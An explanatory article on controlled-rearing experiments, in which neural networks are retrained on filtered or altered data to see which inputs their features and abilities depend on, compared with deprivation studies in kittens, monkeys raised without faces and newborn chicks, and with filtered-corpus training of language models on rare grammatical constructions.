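# Controlled-rearing experiments on neural networks: retraining on altered data to find where features come from

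## What a controlled-rearing experiment on a neural network is

A controlled-rearing experiment tests which training data a neural network's abilities and internal parts depend on. Researchers train one network from scratch on data they have filtered, replaced or otherwise altered, train another on the ordinary data, and compare the two. The name comes from comparative psychology, where experimenters control what newborn chicks see (*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, 2025). For language models, *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) defines the method as "manipulating data while holding the model constant". Linguists also call the method filtered corpus training when they delete chosen sentences from the training text.

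A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the error on that batch. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different weights. Nobody writes the final weights by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

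When a network processes an input, each of its units (or neurons) outputs a number called an activation. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the activations, responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of units in one layer. Researchers need directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues apply a stricter test than response alone, calling something a feature only if changing it also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

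A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, many of those components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens available to it and passes on a weighted mixture of their information. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that property.

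### What inspection leaves open

Researchers can learn a good deal about a finished network with these tools. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves. Images optimised to excite the units contain curves, and so do the dataset images that excite them most. When a curve is rotated, one unit stops firing and its neighbour starts. A curve-detecting algorithm can be read from the weights leading into the units, and when the researchers set such weights by hand, the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

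None of this shows which training images, if any, made the units form, because different training histories could produce the same units. The network may have needed many pictures of round objects, or any pictures with edges may have been enough. The architecture may also favour curve detectors so strongly that the choice of pictures hardly matters.

Finding the training examples that activate a feature does not show where the feature came from either. A unit that responds to French will respond to a French page that was never in the training data, so a strong response does not by itself show that the page helped produce the unit. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies documents that strongly activate the features behind emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. The paper acknowledges that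 these documents may not have contributed to the features, and that the direct test, filtering out or adding such documents during training, was beyond its computing budget. Cost is the usual obstacle. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives it as the reason interpretability research on large language models works mostly on final checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at the end of training.

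### The comparison

Call the ordinary corpus D. The counterfactual corpus D′ is a copy of D changed in one chosen respect. T is the training procedure: the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps, and everything else apart from the data and the random choices. T(D, s) is then the network that comes out of training on D with seed s, and this is the reference model. M is any measurement that gives a number when applied to a network. Over n seeds,

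effect = (1/n) Σₛ [ M(T(D′, s)) − M(T(D, s)) ]

A negative effect means that the alteration lowered the measure. Suppose M is accuracy, three reference models score 82, 80 and 81 per cent, and their counterparts score 75, 79 and 74. The differences are −7, −1 and −7, so the average effect is −5 points. Someone who had trained only the second pair would have measured an effect of −1 point and reported that the data hardly mattered.

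Pairing runs by seed matches them less closely than the formula suggests. The same seed gives both networks the same initial weights but not the same sequence of examples, since the examples differ. With equal numbers of runs on each side, subtracting one average from the other gives the same effect as pairing by seed. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took roughly this approach in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, training five models per corpus with different seeds and comparing each altered-corpus model with the average of the five reference models.

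Fixing the random seed doesn't remove all the variation between runs, either. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting state, with the same batches in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute the differences to the way training is spread over many processors, and they report averages over repeated runs.

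Holding T fixed should include holding the amount of data fixed, because deleting sentences shortens the corpus. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) added extra copies of other sentences to each filtered corpus until the token counts matched. Without a step like this, the effect of removing a particular phenomenon can't be separated from the effect of training on less text.

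### Why this is an intervention

Researchers have easier ways to connect data with features than retraining a model. They can check whether a feature strengthens across the checkpoints of one training run as examples of some kind accumulate, or whether published models trained on more of those examples have more of the feature. Both methods yield only correlations. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, if A correlates with B, A may cause B, but a third factor may equally well cause both. Across checkpoints there is always such a factor, since nearly everything that grows during training correlates with everything else that does. Published models tend to differ in size, data and training recipe at once.

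English speakers accept "the meeting lasted one hour" but reject the passive "one hour was lasted by the meeting". Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, consider two kinds of evidence from which a learner could pick this up. One is frequency, because "last" appears often in the active and almost never in the passive. The other is meaning, because lasting does not affect the hour. Both correlate with speakers' judgments and with each other, since verbs that describe no effect on their object rarely occur in the passive. Even a large amount of ordinary text therefore can't separate the two. An experimenter can separate them by making a verb rare in the passive without changing its meaning.

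The comparison is an intervention because someone sets the property of the data directly, before training begins, so nothing about the resulting network can have influenced it. For Nadkarni and colleagues, a causal effect is a measurable change after a controlled modification. The modified property need not be the only cause, and the behaviour need not vanish. They also warn that removing large sets of documents changes other things, such as word frequencies and the mix of topics. The experiment therefore establishes that the difference between D and D′ as a whole had an effect, and further controls are needed to attribute that effect to the part the experimenter meant to test.

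Interpretability researchers also intervene on trained networks by switching off an attention head or overwriting its activations and watching the output. These interventions show what a component does in the finished network, while retraining on altered data shows what the component needed in order to form.

### Remove, replace, add, or change a statistic

Experimenters alter a corpus in four main ways, and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

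Removing examples from the training data tests whether a model needs them to learn an ability. Misra and Mahowald deleted every sentence they could detect with a phrase like "a beautiful five days", an odd construction in which "a" goes with a plural noun. If the retrained model still has the ability after a clean removal, the removed examples were not necessary for it. If its performance falls to chance, they were necessary, at least for that architecture and amount of training.

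Adding data tests whether it is enough, together with the rest of the corpus, to produce a given behavior. Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text, using it only in active sentences, and varied how often and in what contexts it appeared. The model could then learn how to treat that verb in the passive only from those sentences and the rest of the corpus.

Misra and Mahowald also replaced the original phrases with scrambled versions like "a five beautiful days", which kept the words in the corpus but removed their grammatical order. Replacing data this way tests both whether a model needs the original order to learn the original pattern and whether the scrambled order is enough for it to learn the scrambled one.

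An experimenter can also keep the same kinds of item and change only how often they occur, how they cluster, or what they occur next to, for example by reducing a verb's share of passives. The result is closer to a dose-response curve than to a test of necessity or sufficiency, though lowering a frequency to zero is the same as removal, and raising it from zero is the same as addition.

These experiments rarely give a clear-cut answer. Nadkarni and colleagues studied facts that an open language model had learned during a short stretch of its training, such as which city is the capital of France. They replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both halves of the fact ("France" and "Paris") and retrained the model on the stretch. Accuracy on those facts dropped, but it stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. When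 they replaced every document that mentioned either half, the model stopped learning the facts altogether, but this meant altering 17.3 to 43.7 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Moving documents that mention both halves into an earlier stretch made the model learn the facts sooner, though not all of them. Such documents therefore help the model learn a fact, but the recent ones, at least, are not necessary. Nadkarni and colleagues note that because retraining began from a checkpoint, joint mentions in earlier batches may have contributed. Training a network from scratch on D′ avoids this particular ambiguity.

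The vocabulary can also make results sound stronger than they are. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) presents its deletion runs as evidence that certain examples are necessary for certain attention heads to develop. "Necessary" is too strong a word, because the deletions affected when the heads formed, but the heads eventually reached scores comparable to those in the runs with extra examples.

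### Behavioural and internal measures

The choice of M determines what the experiment is about. Behavioural measures, such as accuracy on a set of questions, use only a network's outputs. Another behavioural measure, standard in the language studies, is sentence preference, in which the researcher gives the model two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and counts a success if the model assigns the higher probability to the correct one.

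Internal measures use the network's activations or attention patterns. A vision researcher might compute a unit's selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to faces than to other objects. Chen and colleagues score attention heads by how closely each behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A researcher can also train a probe on each of the two networks and compare the probes' accuracy.

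Patil and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald, Leong and Linzen, and Nadkarni and colleagues all rely on behavioural measures. These are fine for studying a network's abilities but not sufficient for studying its features or circuits, because two networks can produce the same answers through different internal mechanisms. A network trained on D′ could match the original's accuracy without having formed the same circuit.

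If M measures something inside the network, it has to be a quantity that can be computed for any network, such as the number of face-selective units or the highest head score, because unit 231 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that information is decodable, not that the network uses it. A probe for a phenomenon missing from D′ also usually has to be trained on labelled examples of that phenomenon, so some of its success may come from what the probe learned from those examples.

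### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence for a phenomenon consists of training examples that contain it. Indirect evidence consists of examples that lack it but still help a network learn it.

For example, an experimenter could remove from a corpus every sentence with a prepositional phrase attached to a noun inside its subject, such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The corpus would still contain verb agreement, in sentences like "the keys are on the table" and "the cabinet is old", and prepositional phrases attached to nouns, in sentences like "she dusted the keys to the cabinet". After training a network on this corpus, the experimenter would compare the probabilities it assigns to "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is".

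Two rules would fit the short subjects that remain. A verb might agree with the main noun of its subject, or with the last noun before the verb. The two rules give the same answer for "the keys are" and differ only on the withheld sentences. If the model still favours "are" there, across many such pairs, it has generalised in line with the first rule without any direct evidence. Patil and colleagues ran this test on real text, where other long subjects, such as "the keys that opened the cabinet", may provide indirect evidence for the first rule.

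Success here has more than one possible explanation. The model may have learned the rule from the remaining sentences, its architecture may favour the rule regardless of the data, or the filter may have missed some instances and left direct evidence in the training data. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, since the filter may have removed other useful sentences along with its target.

### The range of designs

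The experiments most like the animal studies give a network the same restricted visual input that a chick received. Language researchers delete a grammatical construction, as in the example above, or train on scrambled and artificial languages to see what a network can learn at all. Researchers studying in-context learning, the use of examples in the current input without any change to the weights, mostly alter sequence statistics such as how tightly repeated items cluster. In vision, some researchers repaint the training images in other styles so that texture stops being a reliable cue, and others remove every face and then look for face-selective units. The largest experiments withhold whole subjects from a language model's training text. In all of these, the experimenters start by guessing which data matter. Influence functions are another way to choose the data. They estimate, without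 retraining, how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less. The experimenter then removes the examples with the highest estimates and retrains to check the estimates.

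## Animals raised in controlled environments, and networks given the same input

Physiologists altered the early experience of animals decades before anyone trained a language model on filtered text. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut for the first two or three months of life. They then opened the eye and recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Most of these neurons respond to either eye in an ordinary cat, but in the deprived kittens almost none responded to the eye that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye for the same length of time had no comparable effect. Hubel and Wiesel later closed the eye at different ages and found that kittens are susceptible from about the fourth week of life to about three months. A period like this, when experience has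 an effect that it lacks later, is called a critical period.

Hubel and Wiesel also recorded from very young kittens with no visual experience and found neurons that already responded to both eyes. Closing one eye had therefore undone existing connections, rather than preventing them from forming. Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, so lack of input can't be the whole cause. The usual explanation is that the two eyes compete for neurons, and a closed eye loses them to an open one. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review of how the cortex develops, note that closing one eye changes how the two eyes share the primary visual cortex but leaves its map of the visual field in place.

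In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper changed what kittens saw instead of cutting off their sight. The kittens lived in the dark except for about five hours a day inside a tall cylinder lined with stripes, which were vertical for some kittens and horizontal for others. A wide collar kept them from seeing their own bodies. Neurons in the primary visual cortex normally respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. In the two cats Blakemore and Cooper recorded from, most neurons preferred orientations near that of the stripes the cat had seen, and none preferred the orientation at right angles to them.

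This result proved hard to repeat. When Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk tried in 1975, the person recording did not know how each kitten had been raised, and the electrode sampled neurons at regular intervals. Regular sampling matters because neighboring neurons have similar preferences, so an electrode that stays in one spot can make a bias appear where there is none. With these controls, kittens raised in striped cylinders showed no clear bias. Kittens that had worn goggles with stripes inside them did, perhaps because goggles move with the head, while a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head and change the angle of the stripes on its retina. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by imaging whole patches of cortex in cats raised among stripes. Up to twice as much cortex responded to the orientation the cats had seen as to the one at right angles, but some cortex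 still responded to every orientation. Striped rearing therefore does change which orientations the cortex responds to, but much less than the 1970 recordings suggested. Researchers who work on networks can avoid the sampling problem by measuring every unit in a layer.

### Monkeys raised without faces

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months and then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred faces, human or monkey, and could tell individual faces apart in both species. Sugita next let each monkey see faces of only one species for a month, which narrowed this ability. Soon afterwards, the monkeys could tell apart faces of the species they had seen but had marked difficulty regaining the ability for the other.

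In adult macaques, several regions along a groove in the temporal lobe, called face patches or face domains, respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces, and compared the animals' brains with those of four macaques that had grown up seeing faces. They tried not to deprive the animals of anything else. The carers played with them several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved, and the monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain.

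Brain scans of the control monkeys showed four or five face patches, in the same places from one session to the next. The three deprived monkeys showed weak, variable or no face selectivity, in the usual places or elsewhere. Yet they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal locations. Their hand-selective areas were, if anything, larger than those of the controls, averaging 311 voxels (cubes of tissue one millimetre across) against 202. General damage to the visual system is therefore an unlikely explanation, by the same reasoning that Nadkarni and colleagues applied to their language model. The group statistics are weak because there were only three deprived animals, but the difference between faces and hands was significant within each one.

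The kitten results are a reason to be careful about the word "formation" in the title, because monkeys may be born with face patches and lose them without exposure. Arcaro and colleagues allow for this in their abstract, where they conclude that experience is necessary for "the formation, or maintenance" of face domains. The timing of normal development favours formation. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) repeatedly scanned four ordinarily raised infants, two of them from ten days of age to more than two years. Stable face patches appeared only at about 200 days. At around one month, the same regions responded more to films of monkeys than to films of scenery, but they responded about as much when the monkeys' faces were pixelated. Some organisation therefore exists before selectivity for faces, which develops mainly because the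 response to other things declines.

The evidence from human infants is less clear. The 2024 review *Face detection mechanisms* describes electrical recordings from babies one to four days old in which a response to face-like patterns seemed to come partly from the cortex, but such recordings can locate the source of a response only approximately.

Sugita's monkeys responded to faces they had never had a chance to learn, while Arcaro's monkeys lacked the cortical regions for faces. Both findings can be true because the first concerns behaviour and the second concerns the cortex. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-standing account in which face processing has two parts. An inborn mechanism, probably in evolutionarily old structures below the cortex, directs a newborn's gaze towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. The faces it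 then sees train the cortex. On this account, a monkey raised without faces would keep the inborn mechanism but lack the cortical regions that develop from seeing faces. Margaret Livingstone, in whose laboratory the masked carers worked, agrees that face processing starts below the cortex but rejects the idea that the brain contains an actual template of a face.

Telling faces apart doesn't strictly require face patches. In monkeys raised without seeing faces, the cortex where these patches normally develop still responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects. A general ability to distinguish complex shapes might also be enough to tell two photographs apart.

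The two studies disagree, however, on looking behaviour. Sugita's monkeys preferred faces, while Arcaro's looked at hands. Age is a poor explanation, since some of Sugita's animals had gone two years without seeing a face. Differences between macaque species may contribute, though Sgadò and colleagues cite a study in which three-week-old rhesus monkeys without face experience also showed a coarse sensitivity to faces. The images shown alongside the faces could also matter. Arcaro's monkeys never saw their carers' faces, so hands were the most interesting thing in their lives. A weak inborn preference for faces might show when the alternative is a dull object but disappear when it is a hand.

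When the deprived monkeys later lived among faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of ordinary monkeys. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that either a critical period had closed or the animals had a lasting difference in what they chose to look at. They also argue that experience determines which categories get a domain, while maps of the visual field present at birth determine where it forms. Young monkeys that learned to discriminate human symbols developed symbol domains in consistent places, even though monkeys cannot have evolved a region for such symbols. Researchers have since tried a similar deprivation on the image classifier AlexNet by removing faces from its training images.

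### Chicks with one object

Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, work with chicks because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from the moment it first sees anything. Monkeys, rats and pigeons all need a parent or a substitute, and a monkey's carers are part of what it sees even if they wear masks. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no carer.

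In a 2013 experiment, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness, carried them to their chambers using night-vision goggles, and housed each one alone. Each chamber was a white plastic box 66 cm long and 42 cm wide with a monitor at either end. For the first week, a single virtual object appeared on one monitor at a time, switching monitors every two hours. It turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Half the chicks saw object A and half saw object B, each from one of two starting views, which made four rearing conditions. Wood based his measure on imprinting, in which chicks become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it.

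In the second week, both objects appeared for 20 minutes of every hour, one at each end of the chamber. The imprinted object appeared from one of twelve 60-degree viewpoint ranges, eleven of them new to the chick. Each range appeared 14 times. Software tracked the chick's position, and a trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the imprinted object than near the other one. The two shapes were chosen so that rotating one could change the image more than swapping it for the other, so a chick that only matched images would often have gone to the wrong end.

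*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79 per cent on the familiar range and 69 per cent on new ranges, where chance is 50 per cent. Wood concluded in 2013 that the newborn brain has built-in mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle.

Experimenters can also use these chambers to test which properties of the input matter, by changing one property and raising new chicks. Chicks that see an object move too fast form a distorted representation of it, and chicks that see it move jerkily fail to recognise it from new views. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with solid-looking virtual objects recognised them, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same shapes did not. A chick can therefore learn from a single object, but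 only if the object looks and moves roughly as real objects do.

### From the chamber to a training set

A network might fail at a chick's task because its input differed from the chick's. To rule this out, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt Wood's chamber in a video-game engine, with the same proportions and objects on its walls. They put a simulated agent inside with a camera on its head. The agent repeatedly picked a random spot, moved there while keeping the object in the centre of its view, and turned its head in six directions. The team collected 80,000 small images this way for each of the four rearing conditions.

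They then trained networks from scratch on the images from one condition at a time. Nobody labels objects for a chick, so the networks also learned without labels, using tasks whose correct answers come from the images themselves. An autoencoder passes an image through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct it. SimCLR, a contrastive method, makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by changing the colours, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for other images.

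A later version relies on time instead of artificial alterations. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, write the error for the frame at time t as

loss(t) = −log { [exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }

Here zₜ is the list of numbers that the network produces for frame t, sim measures how alike two such lists are, and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. The sum in the denominator runs over all the other images in the batch. The error falls when a frame's output resembles those of the next two frames more than it resembles the rest. Three frames cover about 300 milliseconds, in which the agent moves and the object turns only slightly, so the network learns to treat neighbouring views as alike. A chain of neighbouring views can connect two views that look quite different.

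After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it. They recorded new images in the virtual chamber, covering both objects and all twelve view ranges, and trained a probe to identify which object was in view. In the main test, they trained the probe on eleven ranges and tested it on the twelfth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every range.

### What the networks learned

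Pandey and colleagues first tested convolutional networks, which have some assumptions about images built in because they apply the same small filters at every position. Five methods that train without labels scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, with SimCLR scoring highest. Brains probably don't send error signals back through the whole network, and a sixth method that avoids doing so also scored well above chance.

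The chicks averaged about 70 per cent over the twelve ranges, but it is more informative to compare the trained networks with the same networks before training.

| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% | 24.7 |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% | 28.8 |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% | 4.2 |

The untrained 34-layer network, with random weights, scored higher than the chicks, so matching the chicks' score is not by itself evidence that a network learned anything from the chamber. The four-layer network is better evidence of learning, because it started almost at chance and reached 77 per cent. Deeper networks gained less from training, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between what the architecture provides and what the network has to learn.

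Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks, and engineers generally expect them to need more data. They cut an image into patches, here 8 by 8 pixels, and learn from the data which patches to combine. In the 2023 comparison, the transformers trained with the time-based error matched or beat the chicks, and they improved steadily as the number of training images rose. A convolutional network trained with the same error scored 7.3 points higher. Another kind of transformer, trained to fill in missing pieces of video, scored 19.6 points lower than the convolutional network but also matched the chicks.

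The chicks and the networks were tested on the same images, but the scoring favoured the networks. In the main test, the probe was trained on labelled examples of both objects from eleven of the twelve ranges of views, while the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test week. Lee and colleagues narrowed this gap in steps. When they trained the probe on a single range of views, networks trained by the two contrastive methods still performed about as well as the chicks, though the probe still had labelled examples of both objects.

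The fairest version of the comparison uses no labels. A chick's choice can be treated as a judgment of which of two objects is more like the one it knows. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) gives the probability of choosing the familiar object as S₁^γ / (S₁^γ + S₂^γ). S₁ and S₂ are the similarities of the familiar and new objects to what the chick remembers, and γ sets how sharply the choice depends on the difference between them. If the familiar object is twice as similar and γ is 1, the chick should choose it two-thirds of the time. The networks in that paper were trained on every view of both objects, so it tests the choice rule and not the effect of restricted input.

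Pandey and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks that had seen only one object from one range of viewpoints. They attached a decoder to each frozen network, trained it to reconstruct the training images, and measured its errors on the test images. A larger error on the new object would mean that the imprinted one was more familiar. The error was larger on the new object for the convolutional network and for three of the four sizes of transformer, but the largest transformer showed no reliable difference. So networks can pass something close to the chicks' test, though less uniformly than one would expect from the probe scores.

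The pattern of errors gives some further support. The chicks largely agreed on which of the twelve ranges were harder. All the networks that learned from time, except the smallest transformer, tracked the chicks' average across the ranges at least as closely as a typical chick did. A correlation over only twelve points can't show that networks and chicks use the same features, and Pandey and colleagues don't claim that it does.

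One experiment by Pandey and colleagues comes close to comparing D′ with D. They trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of images from cameras worn by adults going about their day, then gave them the chamber test. Of eleven types of network, seven scored higher after training on the natural footage, two scored higher after training on the chamber images, and two showed no significant difference. The researchers describe performance as similar and conclude that the task does not require rich visual experience. That seems right, but the comparison favours the chamber-trained networks, because the test images came from the same white box and half of them showed an object those networks already knew.

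Because of these results, the Wood laboratory withdrew its 2013 conclusion. It now holds that the newborn brain has general mechanisms for learning from sequences of views, and that these are enough. The network results show that the chicks' visual input contains what a learner needs to recognise objects from any angle. This removes the main argument that the ability is inborn, but chicks could still be born with it even though it can be learned.

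### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

Networks have several advantages over animals as experimental subjects. Researchers know every pixel of the input. They can copy one set of initial weights into all four chambers, or train the same network with and without faces, which no one can do with a monkey. Pandey and colleagues trained twelve networks of each type, three seeds in each of the four conditions, while the claim about face patches rests on three animals. Researchers can also measure a network before it has any experience. Hubel and Wiesel had to examine other kittens to learn that the connections were there beforehand, whereas the untrained scores in the table come from the same architecture with its starting weights.

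The networks' input only approximates what the chicks saw. The simulation shows what a chick could have seen, without its own wings and feet, and no camera recorded what any particular chick did see. Comparisons of the amount of input are even rougher. A chick that takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time sees about three million images in its first week. Pandey and colleagues point out that 80,000 training images is far fewer, but their networks went through the training set 100 times, which makes eight million presentations for a set of that size. The networks therefore saw fewer distinct views than a chick, but it isn't clear that they received less input overall.

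Animals also choose what they look at. A chick walks up to its imprinted object and stays there. The agent moved at random, but its programmers made it keep the object in view, and Lee and colleagues deleted every image without an object in it. The researchers therefore did by hand some of what imprinting does for a chick. These choices can be important, since what Arcaro's monkeys looked at may have helped determine which domains developed.

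Animals and networks also differ in what they have before training. A network starts with random weights and an architectural prior, the preferences built into its structure and learning rule, whereas evolution has shaped a chick's brain, which is also active before the chick sees anything, as waves of firing cross the retina. Sgadò and colleagues report that chicks with no visual experience approach a schematic face more than similar patterns, and that young chicks that have never seen a face have neurons selective for face-like patterns. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), a study of sixteen chicks, reports that the birds expected hidden objects to go on existing even when their visual experience contradicted this. A network that only fits its input ought to follow the contradictory evidence. Training networks in the chamber used for that study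 would therefore test the Wood laboratory's account harder than testing whether they recognize new views.

Critical periods also complicate the comparison. Wood waited a week before testing so that the critical period for imprinting would end, and Pandey and colleagues imitated this by freezing the weights. But the chicks kept seeing both objects throughout the test week and may have kept learning about them. Networks can have critical periods too. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported in 2019 that image classifiers trained on blurred pictures early on stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp ones, while the same blur later in training did little lasting harm. A network's critical period depends on the course of training rather than a biological clock, so an experimenter can move it, or avoid the question by altering the data throughout training.

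## Removing a grammatical construction from the training text

A researcher can delete the passives from a corpus and train a language model on the rest, which would be impossible to do with the English a child hears. Linguists are interested in such experiments because people correctly judge many sentences whose constructions they have rarely or never heard. Noam Chomsky and others took this as a sign that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. A language model that masters a withheld construction weakens that inference, because it starts with no knowledge of English.

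### Minimal pairs

A small language model only continues text, so researchers can't usefully ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. Instead, they compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences in a minimal pair, one grammatical and one not, which differ as little as possible, often by a single word. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would pass half the time. Probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the event is, but these influences mostly cancel because the two sentences are nearly identical.

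Many experiments take their pairs from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and covers twelve areas of grammar. In one set, the model has to choose "Only Bill would ever complain" over "Even Bill would ever complain". Leong and Linzen's models, trained on only 100 million words, chose correctly 76.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than OpenAI's GPT-2, which had about 80 times as much data.

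### "A beautiful five days"

The construction that Misra and Mahowald deleted also has an unusual word order, since a number normally comes before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". They chose it because it is rare. Their corpus, BabyLM, has 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has heard by adolescence. By searching part-of-speech tags, they found the construction 2,448 times in 11.5 million utterances, or in about 0.02 per cent of them. They refined the search until it caught 17 of the 18 instances in a hand-labelled sample, and the one it missed contained what looks like a typing error.

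The test used 2,027 examples that human raters had scored above 7 out of 10 and that did not occur in the corpus. It compared each example with four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days".

Three of the four corruptions have a word missing, and a shorter phrase tends to get a higher probability simply because there are fewer probabilities to multiply. Altering a corpus also alters its word frequencies. Misra and Mahowald therefore scored each phrase with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

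SLOR(C) = (1/|C|) · log [ p_m(C | prefix) / p_u(C) ]

C is the phrase and |C| is its length. p_m is the probability the model gives the phrase given the preceding words, and p_u is the phrase's probability based on word frequencies alone. Suppose a phrase of four tokens has p_m = 10⁻⁸ and p_u = 10⁻¹⁶. The ratio is 10⁸, its natural logarithm is 18.4, and dividing by the length gives a SLOR of 4.6. If swapping two words lowers p_m to 10⁻¹⁰, p_u stays the same because the words are the same, and SLOR falls to about 3.5.

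A model gets an item right only if it scores the real phrase above all four corruptions. Chance is 20 per cent, because a model that scored the five phrases at random would rank the real one first one time in five. Misra and Mahowald put it at 6.25 per cent, or one half to the fourth power, but this treats the four comparisons as independent when they all involve the real phrase's score. Their results are well above both figures. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words got every item wrong.

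Models trained on the full corpus averaged around 70 per cent over three seeds. Two much larger public models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, reached 78 and 83 per cent. When Misra and Mahowald deleted the 2,448 instances, accuracy fell to 47 per cent. Direct evidence helped, but the models learned a good part of the construction without it. They also learned some of its finer restrictions. People find "a blue five pencils" unacceptable, because colour describes each pencil rather than the group, while adjectives of quantity like "mere" and "hefty" sound natural. Models trained without the construction showed the same preference as the reference models.

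The scrambled corpora show that the network did not find all fixed arrangements of these words about equally easy, so the 47 per cent score is evidence about English in particular. In one of these corpora, Misra and Mahowald rewrote every instance in the order "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this corpus scored 37 per cent on the scrambled order, which they had seen more than two thousand times, and around 43 per cent on the real construction, which the search had removed. Something in the rest of the corpus made the real order easier to learn.

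The search could still have missed some instances, so Misra and Mahowald allowed for 300, far more than the hand-labelled sample suggests. They replaced 300 of the instances they had found with a scramble, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether so few examples were enough to teach the scramble or weaken the real construction. The scores for both changed little. This is limited evidence, because the 300 scrambles competed with more than 2,000 real examples, whereas missed instances in the filtered corpus would have had no competition. Leaving 300 real examples in the filtered corpus would have been a more direct test.

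### Which other phrases helped

Misra and Mahowald next looked for the indirect evidence. They guessed at candidates from linguistic theory, although one can also find candidates using influence functions. They then removed each candidate from the corpus along with the construction itself.

One candidate was the same phrase with "the" or another determiner in place of "a", as in "the beautiful five days". The corpus had 15,781 of these, and removing them made almost no difference. Another candidate was phrases like "a few days" and "a couple bottles", in which "a" already goes with a plural noun. Removing the 55,373 instances of these lowered the scores of unseen examples considerably. So did a wider removal of 62,744 instances, which also took out sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural amount takes a singular verb. Misra and Mahowald report that removing the phrases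 that treat an amount as singular made the construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. The models had plausibly learned from such phrases that a plural amount can count as one thing, which would make "a beautiful five days" less strange.

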